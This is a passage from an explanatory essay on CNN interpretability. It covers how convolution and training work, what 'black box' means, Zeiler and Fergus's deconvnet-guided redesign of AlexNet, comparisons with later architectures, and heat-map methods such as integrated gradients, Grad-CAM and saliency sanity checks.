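# Why convolutional networks are called black boxes, and what interpretation must show before it can improve their features

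## What does it mean to call a convolutional network a black box?

A convolutional network, or CNN, is a computer model that takes in an image as a grid of pixel values, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". CNNs date from the 1980s but came to dominate computer vision only after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used one to win the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up.

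The winning network learned its features, while most of its rivals used features that engineers had designed. A feature is any property of an image that a system computes and may use, such as a vertical edge or a patch of fur. In older recognition systems, as Hadji and Wildes explain in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), engineers first designed operations that turned the image into a more convenient form, and then trained a classifier on the result. A CNN learns both steps from labelled examples. This saves engineers much work, but it also means that nobody chose the features, and nobody can look up what they are.

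### How a CNN turns pixels into a label

The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of numbers, its weights. The filter slides across the image, and at each position the computer multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Here is a patch of image, dark on the left and bright on the right, beside a filter of 3 by 3 weights:

```
image patch            filter
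1  1  1  9  9  9       -1  0  1
1  1  1  9  9  9       -1  0  1
1  1  1  9  9  9       -1  0  1
```

At the far left the filter covers nine 1s, and the sum is −3 + 3 = 0. One step to the right, its left column lies on 1s and its right column on 9s, so the sum is −3 + 27 = 24. The next step gives 24 again, and the last, over nine 9s, gives 0. The four outputs, 0, 24, 24 and 0, are large at the edge and zero where the brightness is even. The filter detects edges, although nothing in it is labeled as an edge detector.

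The network then applies a nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, *x*). It keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If the patch were bright on the left and dark on the right, the filter would give 0, −24, −24, 0, and the ReLU would output only zeros. The filter and ReLU together therefore respond to edges that run from dark to bright, left to right, and ignore the reverse.

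Many layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. Pooling over all four outputs above leaves 24. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 24, 24, and the pooled value is still 24. Pooling therefore preserves the presence of the edge but discards its exact position.

The grid of outputs from one filter is a channel. A layer has many filters and so produces many channels, and each filter in the next layer runs across all of them at once, which lets it combine simple patterns into more elaborate ones. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes the usual progression: edges and simple textures in the first layers, more complex textures in the middle, objects and parts of objects near the end. After the last convolutional layer come one or more fully connected layers. Nothing slides there; each neuron takes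 a weighted sum of every output of the layer before. (A "unit" can be either a channel of a convolutional layer or a single neuron of a fully connected one.)

The last layer gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p_i = e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

Scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "car" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

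Training sets the weights. They start at values unrelated to the task, and a loss function measures how wrong the output is. Classification usually uses cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 1.41 if it shows a dog. The computer then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change as each weight increased. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with new pictures. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained their network on 1.3 million labelled photographs, 128 at a time, and went through the whole set 70 times, which took twelve days on one graphics card.

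### Three meanings of "black box"

Every part of this procedure can be inspected. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which makes 96 × 7 × 7 × 3 = 14,112 weights. The last convolutional layer outputs 256 channels of 6 by 6 values, so the first fully connected layer takes 9,216 inputs. With 4,096 neurons, that layer has about 37.7 million weights. Anyone with the file can print all of these numbers, change one and run the network again. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", and argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity.

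People sometimes call a convolutional network a black box because they have no access to its weights. A company may offer image recognition as a service, returning a label for each picture but keeping the weights private. This is a real obstacle for an outside auditor, but it results from the company's choice, not from the nature of the network, and publishing the weights would remove it.

Researchers who call a CNN a black box usually have its weights, but mean that they don't understand how it works. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. After training, millions of weights give a complete description of the resulting network. Yet Lillicrap and Kording could not say how it tells a cat from a dog,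 except by pointing to the weights and elementary operations.

Someone can have every weight in a network and still not know what the network recognises. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained small CNNs of about 125,000 weights and gave every weight, as text, to the language model Claude Opus 5.5, which could not run any code. The model was good at arithmetic, and correctly inferred from the stored statistics of one barely trained network that training had stopped after about three updates. It was much worse at explaining what the networks recognised. One CNN sorted satellite images into six kinds of land cover with 99.57% accuracy, but the model identified it as a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly found that a feature tied to dark green favoured one particular output, but labelled that output "frog" when it stood for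 trees.

Another of Ahmed's tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a trained network without changing anything else. The language model still found which four outputs belonged together, but it named them using the public dataset's order, which it had memorized, and all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong. The result shows that a reader can have every number, calculate correctly with many of them, and be badly mistaken about what the network detects. It does not show that the weights are indecipherable, because these tests are mostly single runs with one model, and Ahmed grants that tracing 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be beyond any reader.

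The term is also applied to training, because no accepted theory explains why gradient descent arrives at weights that work. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) contrasts deep networks with linear models, whose training provably converges to a unique solution. Deep networks had no such guarantee that training would work on a new problem. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) observed that the main thing known about the "good" weights was that optimisation could find them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, still lists why training finds such weights among the field's organising questions.

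Simon and colleagues are more hopeful. They see the beginnings of a theory in simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly and in regular laws that relate performance to scale. But they concede that practitioners still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error. The theory they expect would mostly describe coarse statistics of learning, much as physics describes a gas by its temperature and pressure. Even if it succeeded completely, we could still not know what channel 40 of the fourth layer responds to. Interpretation methods aim mainly to explain what a particular network has learned, which is a separate problem from explaining how networks learn.

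### Why the weights are so hard to read

Convolutional networks are called black boxes partly because they are deep. A first-layer filter acts directly on pixels, so its weights can be displayed as a small picture that shows an edge or a patch of colour. A second-layer filter acts on the 96 channels of the first layer, so its weights are meaningful only to someone who already knows what those channels detect. Each further layer adds more channels that must be understood before the next layer can be. Zeiler and Fergus noted that, for this reason, researchers had mostly looked only at first-layer filters.

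The nonlinear steps also make the network harder to interpret. Without them, one could multiply the layers together into a single weighted sum per label and read off how much each pixel counts towards "cat". ReLUs set negative values to zero, so some units contribute nothing, and which units these are depends on the picture. A given pixel may therefore count for "cat" in one photograph and against it in another. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, say that experts struggle to tell what any one neuron or connection does because so many nonlinear parts interact.

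However, a network that somebody has designed can be quite legible, so size and nonlinearity do not fully explain why networks are hard to understand. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated an MIT experiment in which the language model GPT-6 Astra writes the weights of a small network (not a CNN) that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. In the network reported by the MIT researchers, only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. In the replication, two language models used the weights and the rules of the game to each translate a Breakout network written by Astra back into an ordinary program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Goworek and colleagues conclude that "a network written this way is not a black box".

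They then asked Astra for networks that recognize handwritten digits, again without training them or seeing the images. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy. A crude method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit reached 82%, and a trained network of the same size reached about 97%. Breakout has a short strategy that one can write down and then encode, but even for digits, about the easiest problem in computer vision, the best design Astra could state was far weaker than what training produces.

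Lillicrap and Kording suspect that this gap is permanent, or nearly so. A person can play perfect tic-tac-toe with three rules, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go or for telling apart the objects in photographs, and attempts to compress ImageNet classifiers had stalled at around 100,000 free parameters. On their view, most of what such a network contains is detail about the world, such as what balloons look like, which cannot be summarized. This is a conjecture, and they allow that somebody may yet understand an ImageNet network. Even if they are right, one can know a useful amount about one feature without a compact account of the whole network.

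### What the complaint was about

Zeiler and Fergus objected to not knowing how CNNs worked for two reasons. It was "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint, and it meant that "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error". The scientific objection would hold even if CNNs could not be improved, whereas the engineering objection depends on trial and error taking substantial time or compute.

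Liu and colleagues, who spent a year building a visual tool for CNNs with six deep learning experts, report that a single training run could take days or weeks, and that lessons from one run, whether it succeeded or failed, were hard to apply to the next model. They also describe a need for help with debugging. When training failed, the existing software showed the loss and the gradients, but the experts still could not tell what was wrong with the design.

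Hadji and Wildes complained that much of the field used the CNN as "a black box that works". They divided the problem into two questions: what exactly the filters have learned, and why some architectures do better than others. Answering the first may do little to answer the second. Someone who discovers that a certain channel detects fur, for example, still knows little about whether the network should have had another layer.

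A different demand for explanations came from outside research, as programs began to affect loans, job applications and prison terms. New European rules proposed a "right to explanation" for the people concerned. Lipton pointed out that nobody had settled what such an explanation would look like, or how to prove it correct "and not merely appeasing". To help the person affected, it would have to give reasons that can be shown to be false, and a way to overturn the decision if they are.

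Lipton argues more generally that people ask for interpretation when a test score leaves out something they care about. A later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, gives a visual example. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a dataset, a classifier may learn to label everything orange a basketball. It will score well on held-out pictures from the same dataset but mislabel a pumpkin. In a more serious example from medicine, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

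Lipton argues that one good explanation won't necessarily serve all these purposes, and the cases support him. A doctor may get real help from a program that displays similar past patients, even if the display doesn't explain how the program works. That kind of display gives little help to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. An engineer needs to know which part to change, and an explanation for that purpose can be as technical as necessary. Even "trust" has more than one meaning. If it means only confidence that the model will be accurate, a good enough test record provides it without any explanation. Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a method interpretable should state the objective and show evidence that the method meets it. By that rule, a claim that interpretation leads to better features needs evidence about the features, and viewers' satisfaction with an explanation doesn't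 provide it.

### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Lipton also separates two ways of meeting such demands. One is transparency, where a person can follow the model itself. In the strictest form, the person could carry out the whole calculation in a reasonable time. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network alone needs about 170 million multiplications per picture, which would take more than five years at one per second. Lipton adds that a linear model with enough inputs also fails this test. A weaker form requires only that each part have an intuitive meaning. It takes experiments to find out whether the units of a CNN have one.

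The alternative is post-hoc interpretation, which means training the network without requiring it to be understandable and explaining it afterwards. The methods for vision models fall into three broad families. Heat maps, also known as saliency or attribution maps, score each region of a picture by its supposed importance to one output. Pictures of units show what activates a chosen unit, using either photographs that activate it strongly or feature visualisation, which synthesises an image to activate it as strongly as possible. Methods based on named concepts link a word such as "dog" or "striped" to a unit or to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of several units.

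All three are attractive because they don't reduce the network's accuracy. But the explanation is separate from the computation it describes, so it may not be faithful to what the network computes. A viewer can see only whether it looks reasonable, and Lipton warned that methods tuned to satisfy their audience could give "misleading but plausible explanations".

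## What is the difference between explaining a feature and improving it?

Explaining a feature means finding out something true about an existing network, whereas improving it means producing a different network. A correct explanation therefore doesn't change the network's accuracy. Here, a feature is better if it improves a stated measure, such as accuracy, on images of a stated kind.

### From a picture to a better network

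Imagine a CNN that tells cows from camels. Some interpretation method produces a picture for one of its channels, and the picture shows grass. An engineer who wants to build a better network from this needs six claims to be true:

1. The picture depends on the trained weights. If a network with random weights gives much the same picture, it reveals nothing about what training produced.
2. The description holds on real images. The channel responds to photographs of grass, and not to anything green.
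3. The network uses the channel. A channel can respond to grass and still have little effect on the label.
4. Relying on grass is a fault for the purpose that the network serves.
5. A particular change to the data, the architecture or the training removes the fault.
6. The gain appears on new images, which nobody used to train the network or to choose the change.

Any of these can fail even if the ones before it hold. For instance, the engineer might delete the grass channel and find that the network gets the same information from a channel that responds to sand. Retraining starts from new random weights, so the new network may also develop different features that the old explanation doesn't describe.

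An engineer can also skip the explanation, try many changes, and keep whichever raises accuracy on new images. This is the trial and error that Zeiler and Fergus complained about, and it often works. An explanation therefore helps the engineer only if it leads to a good change in fewer trials, or to one that nobody would otherwise have tried.

Whether a feature is a fault can depend entirely on where people use the network. Suppose that the CNN could decide by the shape of the animal or by the ground it stands on, and that the two features have these (invented) accuracies:

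| Feature | Photographs from home | Photographs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Object (the animal's shape) | 90% | 90% |
| Background (grass or sand) | 95% | 50% |

At home, cows nearly always stand on grass and camels on sand, so a network that relies on the background is right 95% of the time. Elsewhere the background doesn't help, and with two equally common labels the network is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The explanation "it relies on background" is true in both places, but switching to the object feature lowers accuracy by 5 points at home and raises it by 40 elsewhere. If a fraction *p* of the photographs comes from elsewhere, the background feature averages 95 − 45*p* per cent, which falls below the object feature's 90% once *p* exceeds one ninth. So someone should change the network if they expect 20% of the photographs to come from elsewhere, but not if they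 expect 5%.

The example also shows why training would not correct the fault. If the two features err independently, they disagree on 14% of the photographs from home, and the background is right in about two thirds of those cases. Gradient descent on home photographs would therefore give the background more weight, and a test on other home photographs would confirm the choice. Elsewhere the features disagree half the time, and the object feature is right in 90% of those cases. A picture of the channel can prompt the engineer to ask which feature is more reliable elsewhere, but the engineer needs photographs taken elsewhere, or prior knowledge about cows, to find out.

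### How a deconvnet works

Zeiler and Fergus made the best-known early attempt to use pictures of features to improve a network. They used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs a trained CNN's operations backwards from one chosen activation to the pixels and does no learning of its own.

The computer first passes a photograph through the CNN in the usual way. At each max-pooling step it records which position held the largest value, and these records are called switches. The user then picks one activation and sets all the others in that layer to zero. Three operations follow, and the computer repeats them for each layer on the way down:

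- **Unpooling** puts each value back in the position that the switch recorded, and fills the rest of the pooling region with zeros.
- **Rectification** applies a ReLU. The CNN's own activations are never negative after a ReLU, so Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a reconstruction of them should not be either.
- **Filtering** sends each value back through the weights that produced it. The transposed version of a 3 by 3 filter multiplies one value by each of the nine weights and adds the results to the nine positions that the filter had covered.

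The edge detector from the previous section makes a small example. Its outputs were 0, 24, 24 and 0, and pooling kept a single 24. If the switch records the first of the two tied positions, the deconvnet computes:

```
value to explain             24   (switch: position 2)
after unpooling               0   24    0    0
after rectification           0   24    0    0
after transposed filter       0  -24    0   24    0    0
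```

The last line is one of three identical rows of pixels. The rows show a dark stripe to the left of a bright one, the kind of edge the filter detects, roughly where it occurred. They don't reproduce the original brightness values of 1 and 9.

The switches come from the photograph, so a deconvnet reconstruction reflects the photograph as well as the weights. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that this makes each reconstruction resemble a small piece of the input, and later researchers have questioned how much, if at all, such reconstructions depend on the trained weights.

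Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet to reconstruct the nine strongest activations of randomly selected channels, and showed each reconstruction beside the matching patch of photograph. Corners and combinations of edge and colour appeared in the second layer, meshes and text in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions all showed the grass in the background. They suggested a description of the channel that someone looking at the photographs alone would probably have missed.

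### Covering parts of the image

A network can have a channel that responds to grass without using grass to choose the label. To find out what affected the label, Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion testing. They slid a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at each position, recording the probability of the correct label, the most probable label, and the activity of the fifth-layer channel that had been strongest in the uncovered photograph. Unlike a deconvnet picture, occlusion testing is an experiment, because it changes the input and measures the effect.

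In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest channel responded to the dog's face. Covering the face lowered both the channel's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In this case the classifier relied on the same part of the photograph that the channel's visualisation showed.

In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to text on the car, but the correct label depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, of people and a dog, the strongest channel responded to faces, but the classifier was most sensitive to the dog. The classifier uses 256 channels in that layer, and the most active one may not matter most. An engineer who had seen only the picture of the text channel might have tried to stop the network from responding to text, with little effect on the label.

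Occlusion can show that a region matters, but not which channel carries the information, because covering the wheel disturbs every channel that responds to wheels. If either of two wheels is enough for the right answer, covering one at a time has little effect and both look unimportant. Some of the drop in probability may also come from the grey square itself, which was not in the training images and adds four new edges to the picture.

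Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network treats the same part of different dogs alike. They took five frontal photographs of dogs, masked the left eye in each, and noted whether each entry in a layer's output went up or down. Then they counted how often the direction of change differed between dogs. A low score means that hiding a left eye has a consistent effect. In the fifth layer the scores were 0.069 for left eyes, 0.067 for right eyes and 0.079 for noses, compared with 0.107 for random parts of the dog. By the seventh layer the difference had nearly disappeared. The test used only five dogs, but it supports the idea that the fifth layer encodes parts of a face.

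Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network responds to objects and "is not just using broad scene context". Their three photographs fit that conclusion but can't show how often it holds across ImageNet.

### The redesign

Zeiler and Fergus set out to improve AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. They trained a copy and looked at its first two layers. The first-layer filters were a mixture of very fine and very broad patterns, with few in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing artefacts, which they blamed on the first layer's stride of 4, meaning that each filter moved 4 pixels at a time.

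Aliasing occurs when a system samples a fine pattern too coarsely and produces a false, broader one. If stripes repeat every 5 pixels and a filter moves 4 pixels at a time, each step lands on a different point in the stripes' cycle, and the filter reaches the same point again only after 20 pixels. Its outputs therefore look like those from stripes 20 pixels apart. A filter that moves 2 pixels at a time samples closely enough to follow the real stripes.

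Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, and the stride from 4 to 2. The new network's second-layer pictures no longer had the artefacts, and fewer of its first-layer filters were "dead". While watching the filters during training, they also saw that a few in the first layer dominated the rest, so they scaled back any filter whose weights grew beyond a fixed size, a step they called crucial.

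The usual ImageNet measure is top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct label is missing from the network's five most probable labels. On the 50,000 validation photographs, the copy of AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.1% and the redesigned network 16.5%, a difference of about 800 mistakes. The improvement also held on the test photographs, whose labels the contest organisers withhold. An average of five redesigned networks had an error of 15.3%, compared with 16.4% for the five original AlexNets.

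The new network was better by a stated measure on new images, and the artefacts that prompted the redesign had disappeared. It is much less certain that the artefacts had caused the mistakes. Zeiler and Fergus did not show that aliased channels led to wrong labels, and they changed more than the two settings presented as the remedy. They also raised the second layer's stride from 1 to 2 and restored many connections in the third, fourth and fifth layers, which AlexNet lacked because Krizhevsky's team had split the model across two graphics cards. Halving the first layer's stride also roughly quadruples the number of positions each filter visits, so even with smaller filters, the new first layer does about 60% more multiplication. The 1.6-point improvement could have come from any of these differences, or from several together.

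Two more training runs, one with only the smaller filter and one with only the smaller stride, would have separated those two effects. Each run would have taken twelve days, which was a lot of computing time in 2013.

Their other experiments changed the size of the network and had no stated connection with the pictures. Widening the third, fourth and fifth layers of the new network to 512, 1,024 and 512 channels cut the error again, from 16.5% to 16.0%. Doubling the two large fully connected layers as well brought it back up to 16.9%, because the network began to overfit: it fitted the training photographs more closely but did worse on new ones. They also removed layers from the copy of AlexNet:

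| Layers removed | Top-5 validation error |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| 7 | 18.4% |
| 3 and 4 | 22.1% |
| 6 and 7 | 22.4% |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 50.1% |

Removing four layers raised the network's error rate far more than removing two, and Zeiler and Fergus inferred that overall depth mattered more than any single part. They drew this important conclusion about design from error rates rather than visualizations.

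### What others achieved without the pictures

To judge whether the pictures led to the gain, we would want to know how well designers did without them. Nobody ran that comparison at the time, but other work from 2013 and 2014 gives a rough idea.

*Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (Howard, 2013) kept AlexNet's architecture but changed its training and testing. AlexNet had been trained only on the central square of each picture, which discarded about 30% of the pixels. In a photograph of a cat, this cut off the tail and an ear. Howard's idea came from inspecting the photographs rather than the network. Howard took training crops from the whole picture, varied the contrast, brightness and colour, and averaged the network's predictions over 90 views of each test photograph. Top-5 error fell from 18.2% to 15.9%, a larger drop than the redesign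 achieved, but much of it came from the additional views. With the standard ten views, the error was 17.4%, so the new training methods accounted for about half as much improvement as the redesign.

Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013) also reduced the first layer's stride from 4 to 2 in the more accurate of their two *OverFeat* models. They remarked that a larger stride helps speed but hurts accuracy, and cited no visualisation. Fergus was on the team, so this isn't independent evidence that people would have found the change without visualisation. Their faster model kept 11 by 11 filters and a stride of 4, had wider later layers, and still improved on AlexNet.

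Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) made the fairest comparison in *Return of the Devil in the Details*, where they trained several architectures with the same procedure. Their network CNN-F resembles AlexNet, and CNN-M resembles the redesign. The errors below are for single networks on ImageNet's validation photographs, though Chatfield and colleagues don't specify which set of photographs they used for theirs.

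| Network | First-layer filter and stride | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, copy by Zeiler and Fergus | 11 × 11, stride 4 | 18.1% |
| Redesign by Zeiler and Fergus | 7 × 7, stride 2 | 16.5% |
| Redesign with wider middle layers | 7 × 7, stride 2 | 16.0% |
| Howard, 90 views | 11 × 11, stride 4 | 15.9% |
| Sermanet and colleagues, fast model, one scale | 11 × 11, stride 4 | 17.0% |
| Chatfield and colleagues, CNN-F | 11 × 11, stride 4 | 16.7% |
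| Chatfield and colleagues, CNN-M | 7 × 7, stride 2 | 13.7% |

CNN-M beat CNN-F by 3 points under the same training, which is good evidence for the redesigned architecture as a whole. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first layer's filter size and stride, because CNN-M also has more channels in four of its five convolutional layers. CNN-M's error was also 2.4 points below the 16.1% that Zeiler and Fergus had reported for a similar network. Chatfield and colleagues thought this was probably because they took crops from the whole photograph. If they were right, the cropping method lowered the error almost as much as the redesign did.

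Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, ran the kind of controlled experiments that the earlier work lacked. They shrank the photographs to 128 pixels so that a network much like AlexNet would train in a day, then changed one thing at a time. One experiment concerned the effect of stride. Larger photographs gave higher accuracy, but most of the gain disappeared when they enlarged the first layer's filter and stride to match, so that the later layers received grids of the same size as before. They inferred that larger photographs help mainly by giving later layers more positions to work with, and only slightly by showing finer detail.

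This suggests that a smaller stride might help for reasons that have little to do with aliasing. But it can't fully explain the gain Zeiler and Fergus obtained. They halved the first stride and doubled the second, so the extra positions were gone by the third layer. The smaller stride probably helped, and the pictures led them to it. We don't know whether a designer with the same computer time and no pictures would have done as well.

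### Inspection or search in later architectures

The strongest evidence that pictures guided a successful design comes from the 2013 ImageNet contest. Clarifai, Matthew Zeiler's entry, won with a top-5 test error of 11.7%, compared with 13.6% for Howard's entry. According to the organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Clarifai chose its architectures with the deconvnet technique. However, the entry averaged several large networks, and the report doesn't compare them with networks chosen in another way.

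Most of the leading designs that followed had other origins. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, noted that the best 2013 entries had used smaller filters and strides in the first layer, so the redesign influenced them to that extent. But they developed their own network by fixing the other settings, using 3 by 3 filters everywhere, and adding layers until the error stopped falling, which happened at 19. They argued for small filters on the grounds that three stacked 3 by 3 layers cover the same area as one 7 by 7 layer, but for *C* channels need 27*C*² weights instead of 49*C*², and apply three ReLUs instead of one. When they replaced each pair of 3 by 3 layers in one network with a single 5 by 5 layer to test the idea, the top-1 error, which allows only one guess, was 7% higher.

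Szegedy, Liu and colleagues designed GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 classification contest, from general principles and within a fixed computational budget. Their paper, *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014), cites the Hebbian principle (roughly, that units which are active together should be connected) and the intuition that a network should process an image at several scales. A paper on GoogLeNet's successors, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), offers design rules based on large-scale experiments but calls their usefulness "speculative".

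Mishkin and colleagues exposed a weakness in this sort of search. They combined the best changes from their separate tests, including a new learning-rate schedule, another activation function and a different kind of pooling. These raised the accuracy of their AlexNet-like network from 47.1% to 53.0%, and that of one of Simonyan and Zisserman's networks from 65.1% to 68.2%. The same changes lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 61.9% to 60.6%. Mishkin and colleagues could only guess that GoogLeNet's structure was already too finely tuned. Someone who knew why each change had helped might have predicted where it would fail, which is perhaps the best practical argument for wanting explanations when search takes little compute.

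Designers can also learn from a fault without looking at features. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) reports that an ordinary 34-layer network had a higher error than an 18-layer one, even on the training photographs. Overfitting would have given the deeper network a lower training error. The deeper network also had enough capacity, since it could in principle copy the shallower one and let its additional layers pass values through unchanged. The fault therefore lay in the training. The designers fixed it by adding each block's input to its output, so that a block with nothing to contribute only had to output zeros. With no extra weights, the 34-layer network then had an error 2.8 points lower than the 18-layer one. The designers could only conjecture why the ordinary network had trained so badly, but they had located the fault well enough to fix it.

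An explanation did come first when an expert working with Liu and colleagues used their visual tool. The expert had changed the output and loss functions of a small CNN for CIFAR-10, and training had stalled. After printing out debugging information, the expert had eventually given up. With the tool, the expert saw that the weights were barely changing, that most of them were negative, and that more and more neurons in the higher layers output zero for every class. Each layer receives non-negative values from the ReLUs below it, so mostly negative weights produce mostly negative sums, which the next ReLUs turn into zeros. A neuron that outputs only zeros gets no updates from gradient descent, so its weights stop changing.

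The expert then added batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network so that they are no longer mostly negative when they reach the ReLUs. The previously useless network began to learn and reached an error of 9.43%. The expert had identified the mechanism behind the failure, and the remedy acted on that mechanism. However, the expert identified it by inspecting weights and activity during training. The pictures of learned features were of little help because the network had learned so little.

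The repaired network had an error of 9.43%, which was also better than the 11.33% of the original network, before the expert changed its output and loss functions. But batch normalisation often helps networks that have nothing wrong with them. Mishkin and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of their AlexNet variant from 47.1% to 49.9%. Liu and colleagues did not report how their original network would have done with batch normalisation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over it came from the diagnosis.

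## Does a heat map show what the network relied on?

The expert who worked with Liu and colleagues wanted to know why a network would not train. People with a working network more often want to know why it gave a photograph a particular label. A heat map seems to answer this by scoring parts of the photograph. If the grass under a cow gets the highest scores, whether an engineer can safely conclude that the network uses grass depends on how the scores were computed.

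### Three ways to compute the scores

The simplest heat map is the plain gradient. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. For a heat map the computer instead calculates how one label's score *S*, usually taken before the softmax, would change with each pixel x_i:

G_i = ∂S/∂x_i

If G_i is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03.

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can miss an important input. For example, the output of the one-input model f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with *x* until it reaches 1 and then stays there, which researchers call saturation. At x = 2, a slightly larger or smaller input gives the same output, so the gradient is 0. Yet replacing the input with 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

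Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoids the problem by collecting gradients along a path. The user chooses a baseline image *b*, often plain black, to stand for the absence of any feature. The computer fades the baseline into the photograph in small steps and averages the gradients it finds on the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel's values in the photograph and the baseline:

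IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. For f(x) = min(x, 1), with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(b), a property known as completeness. The scores depend on the baseline. A pixel that already equals the baseline scores 0 whatever the network does with it, so with a black baseline, the fur of a black cat scores 0.

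Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Write A^k_ij for the activity of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*. The computer calculates the gradient of *S* with respect to each of these activities and averages it over all *Z* positions in the channel, which gives the channel a weight. It then adds up the weighted channels and applies a ReLU:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

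M_ij = max(0, Σ_k w_k A^k_ij)

With two channels of 2 by 2 values, and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

```
channel 1        channel 2         weighted       after
(weight 0.5)     (weight -0.2)     sum            ReLU
0  4             0  0               0.0   2.0     0  2
0  0             3  3              -0.6  -0.6     0  0
```

The top right corner counts in favour of the label, while the bottom row counts against it, so the ReLU sets that row to zero. Grad-CAM then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, which makes the map a set of soft blobs. In a network like AlexNet, whose last convolutional layer has only a few positions in each direction, each blob covers a large part of the photograph.

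Gradient maps tend to look like noise, so researchers developed cleaner versions. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but also sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. The result often looks like a finely detailed drawing of the object. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several copies of the photograph, each with different random noise added.

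### Replacing the weights with random ones

A heat map can outline a bird without showing that the network recognised it. An edge detector, a fixed filter like the one in the first section, also outlines the bird, and it uses no trained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared such outlines with the output of popular heat-map methods and found some of them strikingly similar. The paper proposed two tests that a sound method should pass.

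The weight test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer or block at a time from the output downwards, and recomputed the map at each stage. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. The test was run on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier randomised in 17 stages, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Another version of the test randomised single layers and left the rest intact.

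The label test uses a new network trained on images whose labels have been shuffled. The network memorised the shuffled labels of more than 95% of its training images, but did no better than guessing on new images. If its heat maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to those labels.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Spearman's rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. They computed it once with the signed scores and once with absolute values, which treat −5 and 5 as the same. The structural similarity index compares local patterns of light and dark, and the fourth measure compares the directions of edges in each part of the maps. To check the scale, they compared random noise with gradient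 maps of 50 photographs, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

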